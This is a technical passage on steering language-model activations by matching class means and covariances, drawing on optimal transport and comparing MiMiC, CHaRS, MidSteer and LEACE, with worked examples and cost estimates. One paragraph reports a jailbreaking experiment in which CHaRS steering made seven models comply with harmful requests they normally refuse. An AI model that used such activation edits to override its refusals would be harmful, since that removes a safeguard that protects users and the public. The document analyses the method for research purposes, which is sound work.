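Engineers had been matching covariances with simpler matrices before 2024. The best-known recipe is to whiten the source activations and then *recolour* them, which means giving them the covariance of the target:

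W = Σ₂^½ Σ₁^−½.

This is the general solution with Q = I. CORAL (correlation alignment) uses it in domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another. Some image style transfer methods also use it, to give a photograph's neural network features the covariance of a painting's features. Singh points out the analogy with detoxification. Style transfer keeps the content of one image and gives it the style of another, and a steered model should similarly keep the meaning of the prompt and produce text typical of the harmless class. The style transfer papers that the thesis discusses use optimal transport.

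Like W*, whitening and recolouring matches the mean and covariance exactly. It also moves activations the least, in mean squared distance, if the two covariances commute (Σ₁Σ₂ = Σ₂Σ₁). Covariance matrices commute when they share a set of perpendicular axes, though the spread along each axis may differ. Nietert and Kuhn state that the identity attains the minimum over orthogonal matrices in this case. The converse follows from the trace argument, because the best Q is unique and equals the identity only if Σ₁^½Σ₂^½ is symmetric, which happens only if the covariances commute.

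In the worked example both covariances are diagonal, so they commute, and diag(1, 2) · diag(½, 1) gives diag(½, 2) again. The two methods give the same matrix whenever the covariances commute. In the tilted case, the recolouring matrix has rows (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, 1.5), so it isn't symmetric. The best Q there is a rotation of about 6 degrees, which whitening and recolouring omits.

Whitening can be done in more than one way. Some software uses Cholesky factors, the triangular matrices L₁ and L₂ for which Σ₁ = L₁L₁ᵀ and Σ₂ = L₂L₂ᵀ, and forms W = L₂L₁⁻¹. Another approach pairs the source's axes with the target's in order of width. All of these match the covariance, and each corresponds to a different Q. The table compares how much each map moves activations beyond the mean shift, for two ellipses of equal size and shape with the target rotated by 45 degrees.

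| Construction of W | Standard deviations 2 and 1 | Standard deviations 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| W* | 0.94 | 56.4 |
| Whitening and recolouring, Σ₂^½Σ₁^−½ | 1.00 | 81.0 |
| Cholesky factors, L₂L₁⁻¹ | 1.15 | 57.1 |
| Pairing the axes by width | 2.93 | 59.2 |

For mildly elongated clouds, the mean squared displacement under whitening and recolouring is only 6 percent larger than under W*, and an engineer might reasonably ignore the difference. For strongly elongated clouds it is 44 percent larger, the worst result of the four maps. Even pairing the axes, which in this example rotates the cloud by 45 degrees, gives a smaller displacement. The gap grows because whitening and recolouring omits Q, and the best Q is now a rotation of about 34 degrees.

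When the axes are paired, the result also depends on which signs the software happens to return for the eigenvectors, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. For the milder pair of ellipses, the same recipe can give a matrix with a transport cost of 2.93, 5.76, 14.24 or 17.07. All four matrices produce the target covariance exactly, so they would all pass a check of the steered class's mean and covariance.

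## When the map is optimal and when it is not

Among all maps that give the source class the target's mean and covariance, including nonlinear ones, W* moves the activations least, a result from optimal transport theory. But a steered class with the right mean and covariance can still look very different from the target class. W* carries the source class onto the target class only under a strong condition on their shapes.

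### The distance between two Gaussians

In 1781, the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked which part of a pile of earth should go where in a hole of the same volume to minimize the total carrying. This is the problem of optimal transport. In steering, the pile is the source class, the hole is the target class, and the quantity to minimize is the total squared distance that activations move. A *transport plan* specifies how much of each source activation goes to each target position, so that the source class empties and the target class fills exactly. A plan may split an activation between several destinations, and a plan that splits none is called a map.

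The smallest average squared distance that any plan can achieve is the squared *2-Wasserstein distance* between the classes. The literature writes it W₂², but D² avoids a clash with the matrix W. Most pairs of distributions have no formula for D². Two Gaussians do:

D² = ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + B².

B², the Bures term, is the squared Bures distance between the covariances. The plan that achieves this distance is the map T(h) = μ₂ + W*(h − μ₁). When the covariances are equal, the Bures term is 0 and the optimal transport is the mean shift.

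Several people arrived at these results within a few years. D. C. Dowson and B. V. Landau published the distance between multivariate normal distributions in 1982. That year, Ingram Olkin and Friedrich Pukelsheim studied how close two random vectors with given covariance matrices can be. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) credits both pairs and describes W* as the geometric mean of Σ₁⁻¹ and Σ₂. In one dimension, W* is σ₂/σ₁, the ratio of the standard deviations. Singh and colleagues take the map from a 1984 paper by Knott and Smith. Matthias Gelbrich extended the distance formula beyond Gaussians in 1990.

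### No rule matches both moments more cheaply

Olkin and Pukelsheim's version of the question is the relevant one for steering, because it doesn't assume Gaussian distributions. Let x = h − μ₁ be the deviation of a source activation from its class mean, and let y be the deviation of the steered activation from μ₂. Assume only that y averages to zero and has covariance Σ₂. The steering rule may be nonlinear, and it may even involve chance. The average squared change is then

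‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2E[xᵀy],

so the cheapest rule is the one with the largest E[xᵀy]. W* is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so it has a square root and an inverse. The squared length of W*^½x − W*^−½y can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

2xᵀy ≤ xᵀW*x + yᵀW*⁻¹y.

The terms on the right have expected values tr(W*Σ₁) and tr(W*⁻¹Σ₂), which are equal because Σ₂ = W*Σ₁W*. Hence E[xᵀy] is at most tr(W*Σ₁), the value that W* achieves. A rule can tie with W* only if y = W*x with probability one. T is therefore the only rule of any kind that matches both moments at the lowest cost.

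Nietert and Kuhn prove the same inequality by bounding the covariance between the original and the moved vectors. They state it for uncentred second moments and allow singular matrices, which the short argument above does not cover.

Some recent papers describe the assumptions behind these maps too broadly. Abdullaev and colleagues attribute assumptions of normality and a single peak to difference-in-means steering, and MidSteer, another 2026 framework, describes Singh and colleagues' method as aligning distributions under Gaussian assumptions. Those assumptions matter for reaching the target class, but not for matching the mean and covariance with the least change to the activations, because the optimisation problem that Singh and colleagues solve contains only means and covariances. Singh and colleagues also note that activations are discrete, so they can't be exactly Gaussian.

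### The best route to wherever the map leads

T also has a property that involves no target class. It is the gradient of the function

φ(h) = μ₂ᵀh + ½(h − μ₁)ᵀW*(h − μ₁),

which is convex because W* has positive eigenvalues. Yann Brenier's theorem connects such gradients with optimal transport. If the source distribution has a density, exactly one gradient of a convex function carries it onto a given target, and that gradient is the optimal transport map. So whatever cloud T produces from the source activations, no other plan reaches that cloud at a lower average squared distance.

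This is plausible because swapping the destinations of two source activations h and g never reduces the total squared distance. If h goes to T(g) and g goes to T(h), the total changes by 2(h − g)ᵀW*(h − g), which is never negative.

This guarantee covers only transport onto a map's own image, so an optimal map can still miss the target class. The mean shift is also the gradient of a convex function, and so is any map that stretches each coordinate by its own positive factor. These maps are all optimal in this sense, as is one that shrinks the whole class to half its size around the wrong centre. The theorem does rule out whitening and recolouring when the two covariances don't commute. The map's matrix isn't symmetric in that case, so the map isn't the gradient of any function. If the source class has a density, another map then produces the same steered distribution with a smaller mean squared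 displacement.

### Reaching the target class

Every transport plan onto the target class produces the target's mean and covariance. The inequality for moments therefore applies to all of them, and for any two distributions

D² ≥ ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + B².

This is Gelbrich's bound. Its two sides are equal only if T maps the source class exactly onto the target class. Otherwise, the Gaussian formula underestimates the Wasserstein distance between the classes, and T maps the source class to a distribution that differs from the target's.

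According to *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023), Gelbrich also found that the bound is exact for two *elliptical* distributions whose densities have the same form and differ only in their centre and matrix. A distribution is elliptical if its density is constant along ellipses of the same shape around its centre. The result covers any two Gaussians, but not a Gaussian and an elliptical distribution with heavier tails, because their distances from the centre have different distributions even after whitening. *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (2026) reports that there is no general explicit formula for that case, and that the problem appears in a published collection of open problems.

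Outside the elliptical family, having the same shape up to an affine change is necessary but not sufficient for the map to carry the source class onto the target. For example, suppose the source class has four equally likely activations at the corners (±1, ±1) of a square, and the target class has four at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), which is the same square turned by 45 degrees. Both classes have mean zero and identity covariance, so W* = I and the map does nothing. The Gaussian formula gives a distance of 0, but the true D² is about 1.17. A rotation would carry one class onto the other, but it can't be identified from the means and covariances.

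The error can be much larger. In the earlier single-coordinate example, with source values 1 and −9 and target values −1 and 9, the means and variances agree, so the Gaussian formula again gives 0 and the map leaves every activation unchanged. The true D² is 16, close to the 18 that would result from replacing each source activation with a random target activation.

Clusters cause the same problem, and this case matters more for text. Suppose the toxic (source) class is half insults, centred at (−2, 0), and half threats, centred at (2, 0). The harmless (target) class is half jokes, centred at (6, 2), and half advice, centred at (6, −2). Each cluster is a round Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The source class then has covariance diag(4.25, 0.25) and the target class diag(0.25, 4.25), so W* = diag(0.24, 4.12), which squeezes the source class horizontally and stretches it vertically.

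| | Steered source class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Covariance | diag(0.25, 4.25) | diag(0.25, 4.25) |
| Cluster centres | (5.5, 0) and (6.5, 0) | (6, 2) and (6, −2) |
| Standard deviations within a cluster | 0.12 and 2.06 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Share with second coordinate between −1 and 1 | 37% | 2% |

After steering, the insults and threats still form two thin vertical streaks side by side, and more than a third of the steered activations land in the gap between jokes and advice. A linear classifier can't beat a constant guess at telling the steered activations from the jokes and advice, and neither can any test that uses only means and covariances. A nonlinear classifier would separate them easily.

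Other affine maps would carry the source class exactly onto the target class here, because the clusters are round and equally large. One is a quarter turn followed by a shift, and another is a reflection that swaps the two coordinates, also followed by a shift. Either map moves activations by an average squared distance of 45, while W* moves them by only 40.9, so the least-movement criterion selects W*. If the harmless class had a third cluster, no affine map would carry the source class exactly onto it.

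### Matching clusters instead of classes

Abdullaev and colleagues think that real activations are often clustered. They plotted last-token activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two dimensions and coloured the points by group using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a preset number of groups. The plots are weak evidence of clustering, because k-means produces that many groups even when the points form one continuous cloud. But the researchers also found that harmful instructions in the same group resemble one another, so the groups seem to follow subject matter.

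Their method, CHaRS (Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering), treats each class as a mixture of Gaussians, one per cluster. D² between two mixtures has no closed form, so they use a variant that Delon and Desolneux introduced in 2020, which allows only plans that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. The result is never smaller than the true D², but it is easy to compute. The cost of sending source cluster k to target cluster l is the Gaussian formula for those two clusters. The plan then consists of numbers γₖₗ, the share of the class that goes from k to l. The map is

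T̂(h) = Σₖₗ p(k | h) · (γₖₗ / pₖ) · Tₖₗ(h),

where pₖ is the weight of cluster k, p(k | h) is the probability that h came from it, and Tₖₗ is the mean-and-covariance map between clusters k and l. With one cluster per class, this is MiMiC.

The version that they run is simpler. To avoid estimating and multiplying by large, noisy matrices, the researchers assume that the clusters in each pair have equal covariances. Their jailbreaking experiment uses 416 harmful and 512 ordinary prompts, far too few for a reliable covariance matrix per cluster in a model with thousands of coordinates. Each Tₖₗ becomes a shift from the source centre aₖ to the target centre bₗ:

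T̂(h) = h + Σₖₗ wₖₗ(h)(bₗ − aₖ).

The weights wₖₗ(h) add up to 1 and are larger for source clusters near h. An entropy penalty smooths the plan, and a strength parameter can scale the shift. CHaRS assumes equal covariances for clusters rather than for whole classes. It can still change the covariance of the class, because the clusters move relative to one another.

To show what the transport plan contributes, suppose we move the jokes in the example to (7, 2) and the advice to (5, −2). The transport cost for the insults is 53 to the advice and 85 to the jokes, and for the threats it is 13 and 29. Both toxic clusters are closer to the advice, but the plan has to fill both harmless clusters. Sending the insults to the advice and the threats to the jokes has an average cost of 41, while the reverse has an average cost of 49. The plan therefore chooses the first pairing, and if the weights separate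 the clusters cleanly, each toxic cluster lands exactly on its target.

In the original arrangement, the method fails. The insults and the threats are each equally far from both harmless clusters, so the entropy penalty splits each toxic cluster evenly between the two. The map averages the two shifts and sends both toxic clusters to (6, 0), in the gap between the harmless clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues note that this averaging approximates optimal transport well only when the destinations for a given activation vary little.

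If the weighting function is very wide, every activation gets the same weights, and the formula reduces to the mean shift. Abdullaev and colleagues write that they set the width σ to the median *squared* distance to the cluster centres, whereas the usual rule sets σ² to that value. Taken literally, their rule gives nearly equal weights whenever distances are much larger than 1, so the wording may be a slip. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines how much of CHaRS is still difference-in-means steering.

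The jailbreaking experiment tested how often steering made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. CHaRS beat adding the mean difference on all seven models. The gains were 1 to 7 percentage points, which is only one to seven of the 104 test prompts. The baselines didn't include the full covariance map, so the experiment doesn't show whether clusters matter more than covariances.

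### Optimal for what?

W* is optimal for one problem, and *MidSteer* poses a different one. Gaintseva, Stepanov and their co-workers aim to replace one concept with another while changing everything else as little as possible. They constrain the covariance between the activations and the concept labels, and don't require the source class to have the target's covariance.

Let Z₁ be 1 for texts with the source concept and 0 for all others, and define Z₂ in the same way for the target concept. The problem is to minimise E‖Ah + b − h‖² subject to

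Cov(Ah + b, Z₁) = Cov(h, Z₂).

After the edit, the source concept should have the linear relation to the activations that the target concept had before. The average runs over all texts, whereas Singh and colleagues average over the source class. Write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances of h with Z₁ and Z₂, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of all activations. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, their closed form simplifies to

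f(h) = h + (c₂ − c₁) · c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

The fraction is a linear score for the source concept, and it determines what multiple of one fixed vector the map adds. If the two concepts are equally common, the map sends the source mean exactly to the target mean. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE.

The argument for this objective is that it causes fewer side effects. Suppose the harmless texts cover a wider range of topics than the toxic ones. Matching covariances then spreads the toxic activations along the topic directions, although topic has nothing to do with toxicity. MidSteer changes activations along a single direction and leaves the rest of the spread alone. Singh and colleagues' objective suits cases where the engineer wants to match the target's whole spread, for example to prevent a classifier from telling two groups of people apart.

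MidSteer has no gate, which limits it when the two concepts together cover all the texts. Then c₂ = −c₁, and the map reflects the activations, so it swaps the classes and sends harmless texts toward the toxic side. For concepts that cover only part of the data, the edit can be one-directional. In one test, the researchers steered the image generator SDXL to turn horses into motorcycles, then checked prompts that already asked for a motorcycle. The score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" was 70.7 both without steering and with MidSteer, but 52.9 with ordinary steering.

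The map is optimal for the stated problem at strength 1, but the largest reduction in Llama-2-7B-chat's toxicity score, from 0.371 to 0.281, came at strength 5. If the concepts are equally common, strength 5 moves the average toxic activation five times the distance to the target mean. The main experiments compare MidSteer with ordinary steering and a variant of LEACE, but not with MiMiC.

### Squared distance is a choice

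All of these problems measure disturbance by squared Euclidean distance. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) explains why this choice is arbitrary. If an engineer multiplied one coordinate of the activations by ten and had the next layer divide it by ten, the model would behave exactly as before, but the distances between its activations would change.

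The choice of distance doesn't affect the mean shift, LEACE or MidSteer. Each comes out the same in every linear coordinate system, so it minimises every weighted version of the squared distance at once. W* does depend on the choice, because many maps match the covariance and the measure of distance determines which of them is optimal. In the tilted-ellipse example, W* has rows (0.77, 0.33) and (0.33, 1.44). If a change in the first coordinate counts ten times as much as an equal change in the second, the optimal map that matches the covariance instead has rows (0.79, 0.005) and (0.47, 1.27). This is almost the Cholesky map, which moves points farther than necessary under the ordinary distance.

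A more meaningful measure would be the change in the model's predictions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two activations close together can give very different probabilities for the next token, and that distant ones can give similar probabilities. *FishBack* (2026) measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a small change Δ in an activation h, the divergence is approximately

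½ ΔᵀG(h)Δ,

where G(h), the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Ordinary additive steering amounts to replacing G(h) with the identity.

Under this measure even the mean shift loses its optimality, because G varies from one activation to the next. If G(h) is invertible, the cheapest way to move the source mean by δ = μ₂ − μ₁ is

Δ(h) = G(h)⁻¹ (E[G(h)⁻¹])⁻¹ δ,

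which moves activations further where the predictions are less sensitive. For covariance matching there is no such simple replacement, since the formula for W* needs one fixed measure for the whole class.

The Fisher measure also has limits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses it to penalise steering by its effect on the output, but notes that the approximation is local and that neither it nor the true divergence bounds the other in general. The distance between two class means may be far too large for a local approximation. When the activation goes to a newly trained classifier, as in the biography experiments, the model's next-token predictions are no longer the relevant output.

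## What covariance matching removes that a mean shift leaves

A mean shift guarantees that no linear predictor has a lower log loss than a constant guess, but it leaves the source class's covariance unchanged. Matching the covariance as well extends the guarantee to quadratic predictors, which can also use squares and products of coordinates.

### Quadratic classifiers

A quadratic predictor gives an activation the score

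q(h) = hᵀAh + wᵀh + a,

where A is a d × d matrix. The first term is a weighted sum of products of two coordinates, and those products are the entries of the matrix hhᵀ. A quadratic predictor on h is therefore a linear predictor on a longer list of numbers, made up of h and hhᵀ, and the equal-means theorem from *LEACE* applies to that list. Quadratic predictors can't beat a constant guess exactly when the two classes have the same average h and the same average hhᵀ. If the means agree, the averages of hhᵀ agree exactly when the covariances do.

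Both halves of the proof carry over. The average score within a class is tr(A E[hhᵀ]) + wᵀE[h] + a. If the first two moments agree, this number is the same for both classes, and by Jensen's inequality no quadratic predictor has a lower average convex loss than the constant guess with that score. For the converse, the log-loss argument for unequal means applies again, with the same p and z. When the means agree, the gradient with respect to A at the best constant guess is

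E[(p − z)hhᵀ] = p(1 − p)(Σ₂ − Σ₁).

If the covariances differ, moving A a small step in the direction Σ₁ − Σ₂ lowers the loss. Quirke and Belrose (2025) proved the general version in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, showing that polynomial predictors of degree N can't beat a constant guess when all moments up to order N agree. Their converse covers log loss and similar losses.

Any matrix that satisfies WΣ₁Wᵀ = Σ₂ gives this protection, not only W*.

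The worked example with Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) and Σ₂ = diag(1, 4) shows how much a mean shift can leave. Suppose that both classes are Gaussian and equally common, and that a shift has already given them the same mean. Let x and y be the deviations of an activation from that mean. The source class is wide and the target class is tall, so a sensible rule is to guess "source" whenever |x| exceeds |y|. In the source class, x has standard deviation 2 and y has standard deviation 1, and the probability that |x| > |y| is

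(2/π) · arctan 2 ≈ 0.705.

By symmetry, the rule is right equally often on the target class, so its accuracy is 70.5 percent. No classifier does better, because the log ratio of the two densities is ⅜(x² − y²), which is positive exactly when |x| > |y|. This score also has the form expected from the gradient, since Σ₁ − Σ₂ = diag(3, −3).

A linear rule can still reach 58 percent accuracy by labeling activations far out on one side of the x axis as "source". That doesn't contradict linear guardedness, which concerns convex losses.

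Applying W* = diag(½, 2) gives the source class the same Gaussian distribution as the target. The rule |x| > |y| then labels 29.5 percent of each class "source", so it is right half the time, and no other classifier does better than chance.

Classes that aren't Gaussian can still differ after covariance matching. In the earlier example, the four source activations are the corners (±1, ±1) of a square, and the four target activations are the corners of the same square turned by 45 degrees. The two classes have the same mean and covariance, and all their third moments are zero, so even a cubic predictor can't beat a constant guess. But x²y² is 1 for every source activation and 0 for every target activation, so a predictor of degree four separates the classes perfectly.

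### Trained networks and the first two moments

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested how much neural networks rely on means and covariances by applying the same optimal transport map as MiMiC to images. They treated each image as a vector of pixel values and gave the images of one class, such as airplanes, the mean and covariance of another, such as trucks. They then used image classifiers at many stages of training to label the edited images.

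With ten classes, random guessing would choose the target class 10 percent of the time. A classifier that the edit didn't affect would choose it much less often, because it would still recognise the original class. On CIFAR-10, a ConvNeXt network chose the target class for over 40 percent of the edited images after about 1,000 training steps. The effect later faded, and by the end of training, at about 65,000 steps, accuracy against the target class was often below 10 percent. The decline was small for simple datasets such as handwritten digits. The researchers think the mean and covariance are nearly enough to describe those images, and random images generated from these two moments do look like digits.

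They read this as evidence for a "distributional simplicity bias", the tendency of networks to use low-order moments early in training and higher-order moments later. Engineers steer language models after training, so the layers after the edit may well use the higher-order differences that covariance matching leaves. But these experiments edited pixels, and activations inside a trained model may have simpler distributions than pixels do.

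The same paper relates the moments of text to token frequencies at a model's input, where each token becomes a fixed vector called its embedding. If two collections of texts have the same frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens, adjacent or not, their sequences of embeddings have the same first and second moments. For embeddings averaged over a text, the mean depends only on how often each token occurs, while the covariance also depends on which tokens occur together. The theorem covers only the embeddings, so it doesn't explain what the covariance encodes in deeper layers.

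### Networks trained on edited data

Quirke and Belrose used the same formula to build an eraser, QLEACE, which moves every class to a common mean and covariance, chosen to minimise the average squared change. With two equally common classes, each class moves halfway to the other, and the average squared change over all activations is (‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + B²)/4. This average is twice as large for covariance matching with a fixed target class. In the example above, QLEACE's common covariance is diag(2.25, 2.25).

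Researchers edited image datasets with QLEACE and trained new networks on them. Feedforward networks usually learned more slowly than on the original images. More sophisticated architectures also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. The researchers call this "backfiring". Pixel values have a fixed range, so the original images lie in a box. QLEACE applies a different map to each class, which slants the box differently for each one, and a flexible network can learn to recognise the slant.

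Like mean matching, covariance matching could leave a trace in the steered activations. This would matter to anyone who trains a flexible classifier on them. It matters less during text generation, because the model's later layers were never trained on steered activations and have had no chance to learn the trace.

*MANCE* (2026) avoids the trace by treating all activations alike. Before applying a nonlinear eraser, it applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the class variances differ most, measured by the eigenvalues of the difference between the covariance matrices. The paper uses two directions in all 119 of its settings, arguing that a binary concept has two such axes and that further eigenvectors describe noise. This argument is weak in general, because the covariances of two classes can differ in all d directions, even though their means differ by a single vector.

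Deleting directions also loses more information than rescaling them. In the two-coordinate example, the difference between the covariances is diag(3, −3), so *MANCE*'s projection would delete both coordinates, whereas W* only rescales them. Quirke and Belrose tried a related projection on images, also after LEACE, and in most cases networks learned the projected data more easily than data that had gone through LEACE alone. They suspected that removing high-variance directions helped training, but their check was inconclusive.

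### Words that still cluster by gender

Researchers studying gender bias had earlier found limits to removing a single direction from word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiasing methods that greatly reduced bias by their inventors' definition, roughly the difference between a word's similarity to "he" and its similarity to "she". They argued that the methods mostly hid the bias, because it could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words.

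According to a blog summary of the paper, also titled *lipstick on a pig*, Gonen and Goldberg sorted the most gender-biased words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' gender associations 99.9 percent of the time before debiasing, 92.5 percent after one debiasing method, and over 85 percent after another. A classifier that predicted a word's gender association from its vector was right 98 percent of the time before debiasing, 88 percent after the first method, and 96 percent after the second.

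Singh and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019) to show that activations may still cluster by gender after linear guarding, and present covariance matching as a remedy. But the 2019 result probably reflects a difference in means. Gonen and Goldberg used k-means, which separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear rule could recover most of the gender associations. The two groups' mean vectors therefore almost certainly differed, and mean matching or LEACE would have removed that difference. The experiment shows that hiding a concept along one chosen direction isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the remaining information is in the covariances.

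### Expected bias by neighbours

Singh and colleagues turned the idea of clustering into a formula. Let h and h′ be two activations that one draws independently from the source class, and let g be an independent draw from the target class. The *expected bias by neighbours* is

β = | E‖h − h′‖² − E‖h − g‖² |.

β compares the average squared distance within the source class with the average squared distance between the classes. The paper's Proposition 4.3 states that β is 0 after mean-and-covariance matching, whatever the distribution of the activations.

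The proof needs one fact. For independent vectors u and v, the average squared distance E‖u − v‖² is the sum of their total variances plus the squared distance between their means, because the product of their deviations averages to zero. This gives

within the source class: 2 tr Σ₁,

between the classes: tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ + ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖².

After the map, the source class has mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. Both figures become 2 tr Σ₂, and β is 0. (The published proof puts a factor of ½ in front of the distances and writes Σ₁ for the covariance of the steered class, which should be Σ₂. Neither affects the conclusion.)

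### What the measure misses

Subtracting the two figures before any edit gives

β = | tr Σ₁ − tr Σ₂ − ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² |.

β depends on the covariances only through their traces, which are the total variances of the two classes. If the means and total variances match, β is 0 even if the covariances have very different shapes. In the worked example both total variances are 5, so a mean shift alone reduces β from 9 to 0, but the rule |x| > |y| still identifies the class 70.5 percent of the time.

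When the total variances differ, shifting the source class to the target mean and then multiplying all its deviations from that mean by the single factor √(tr Σ₂ / tr Σ₁) makes β zero. No other map that gives the source class the target's mean and total variance moves the activations less. The next table compares the edits for two source classes. Both are centred at (0, 0), and the target is centred at (3, 0) with covariance diag(1, 4).

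| Edit | β for Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) | β for Σ₁ = diag(13, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Mean shift | 0 | 9 |
| Mean shift and one common scale | 0 | 0 |
| Map with W* | 0 | 0 |

The second source class starts with β = 0 even though its mean is 3 units from the target's, because its extra variance exactly offsets the gap. The mean shift removes the gap and raises β to 9. The common scaling then brings β back to 0. However, if the classes are Gaussian and equally likely, the rule |x| > |y| still classifies correctly about 77 percent of the time.

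Part of the trouble is that the definition includes within-class distances only for the source class. If we average the within-class figures of the two classes, 2 tr Σ₁ and 2 tr Σ₂, and subtract the between-class figure, the variances cancel, leaving −‖μ₂ − μ₁‖². A mean shift always makes this balanced version zero, so that version gives no reason to match covariances.

Proposition 4.3 is correct, but it doesn't justify estimating a full matrix with hundreds of thousands of entries. The guarantee against quadratic predictors is a better reason to estimate one, since it fails if the covariances differ in even one entry.

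Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the proposition averages over the whole distribution, and that local neighbourhoods may still encode bias. In the Gaussian example with Σ₁ = diag(4, 1), β is 0 after the mean shift, but with very many activations, about 64 percent of an activation's nearest neighbours would belong to its own class. After W* the share would be 50 percent, so here the full matrix removes local clustering that β doesn't measure.

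For other distributions, activations may still cluster by class after covariance matching. In the earlier single-coordinate example, the source values are 1 and −9 and the target values are −1 and 9. Covariance matching leaves these classes unchanged. The average squared distance is 18 both within the source class and between the classes, so β is 0. But no source activation has the same value as a target activation, so in a large sample an activation's nearest neighbours all belong to its own class.

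## Estimating the map and applying it inside a model

The guarantees for W* hold only if the engineer knows the exact means and covariances of both classes and the class of every activation. In practice, the engineer estimates the means and covariances from a limited set of labelled texts and uses a rule to predict the class at run time. Estimation error does far more harm when matching covariances than when matching means.

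### The procedure

Steering with the full map takes seven steps.

1. Collect labelled texts for both classes, run each one through the model, and record one activation per text. For toxicity, Singh and colleagues used a balanced set of sentences with human toxicity labels, from a public competition on classifying comments.
2. Compute the means μ₁ and μ₂ and the covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. Running totals of h and hhᵀ are enough, so there is no need to store the activations.
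3. Regularise the covariances, which means altering them slightly so that Σ₁ has a usable inverse.
4. Compute W* from its formula, and b = μ₂ − W*μ₁. This takes two eigendecompositions. One, of Σ₁, gives Σ₁^½ and Σ₁^−½. The other, of Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½, gives the square root in the middle.
5. Choose a layer. Singh and colleagues steered only the last one, whose activations determine the next-token probabilities almost directly. Users of additive methods often try many layers and keep the best. A single run can record all layers, but steps 2 to 4 then have to be repeated for each.
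6. Choose a gate, such as a trained classifier or a comparison of the distances to the two class means.
7. During generation, check the activation of each new token. If the gate assigns it to the source class, replace h with W*h + b, and otherwise leave it alone.

Singh and colleagues fitted their toxicity map to the last tokens of complete sentences, but applied it at every step of generation, including mid-sentence. They suggest this mismatch may be one reason their method didn't perform as well as the best detoxification methods.

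Averaging over tokens, the main alternative, can go wrong in step 2 because software pads the shorter texts in a batch with filler tokens, which distort the statistics unless the engineer excludes them. *AEGIS* (Guransh Singh, 2026; not the Singh behind MiMiC), a paper on training robot models, masks the padding for this reason. Collecting its statistics for 3,000 samples at 26 layers took about five minutes on one GPU, but *AEGIS* keeps only each coordinate's variance, not the covariances.

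When an engineer steers several layers, an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit their maps in order. They fit the first layer's map, run the texts again with that map in place, fit the next layer's map to the new activations, and so on. This steered models more effectively than fitting all the maps at once.

### Computing costs

Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, studied the same map outside language models. They report that fitting it to n₁ source samples and n₂ target samples takes on the order of (n₁ + n₂)d² operations for the covariances and d³ for the square roots and the inverse. At d = 4,096, d³ is about 69 billion, which is little work for a GPU, and the engineer does it only once. Running the texts through a seven-billion-parameter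 model takes far more computation, roughly seven billion multiplications per token.

At run time in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, a mean shift at one layer takes d = 4,096 additions per token. Multiplying by W* takes d², or 16.8 million, multiplications, which is still only about a quarter of one percent of the model's own computation. Steering all 32 layers would add about 8 percent, and the 32 matrices would have 537 million entries in total.

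If an activation goes straight into a linear layer with weight matrix A, an engineer can compute AW* in advance and store it in place of A, so the matrix adds no computation when the model runs. Rodríguez and colleagues point this out for their simpler maps. The replacement doesn't work if the activation also feeds other parts of the model, or if the edit is gated, because the model must then be able to skip it.

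### How many texts the covariance needs

The number of labelled texts is usually a tighter limit than computing power. A covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or about 8.4 million at d = 4,096. An estimate from n texts has rank at most n − 1, because the n deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. The estimate of Σ₁ therefore has an inverse only if there are at least d + 1 source texts. (Flamary and colleagues give the condition as n₁ ≥ d, which is one too few if the mean comes from the same samples.)

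With fewer texts than dimensions, W* is undefined because its formula contains Σ₁^−½ and Σ₁ is singular. Using a pseudoinverse doesn't solve the problem. *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem* (2025) extends the theory to singular covariances, but one of its results requires that the target has no variance in any direction where the source has none. Two samples of 500 texts in 4,096 dimensions will practically never meet this condition, because each sample spans its own set of directions. The pseudoinverse version of W* also deletes any part of an activation's deviation from the mean that lies outside the span of the source texts' deviations. With 500 source texts, a new activation would lose its deviation in at least 3,597 directions.

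With more than d texts, the inverse exists but may be very inaccurate. Suppose that both classes are Gaussian with covariance I, so that the correct map is a pure shift, and that the engineer has n texts per class, with n much larger than d. Each estimated covariance differs from I by an error matrix, and the squared entries of this matrix add up to d(d + 1)/n on average. To first order, W* − I is half the difference between the two error matrices. The average squared distances by which the errors move an activation are therefore about

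d(d + 1)/(2n) from the errors in W*,

2d/n from the error in the mean difference.

The covariance correction is (d + 1)/4 times as noisy as the shift, which is about 192 times at d = 768 and 1,024 times at d = 4,096.

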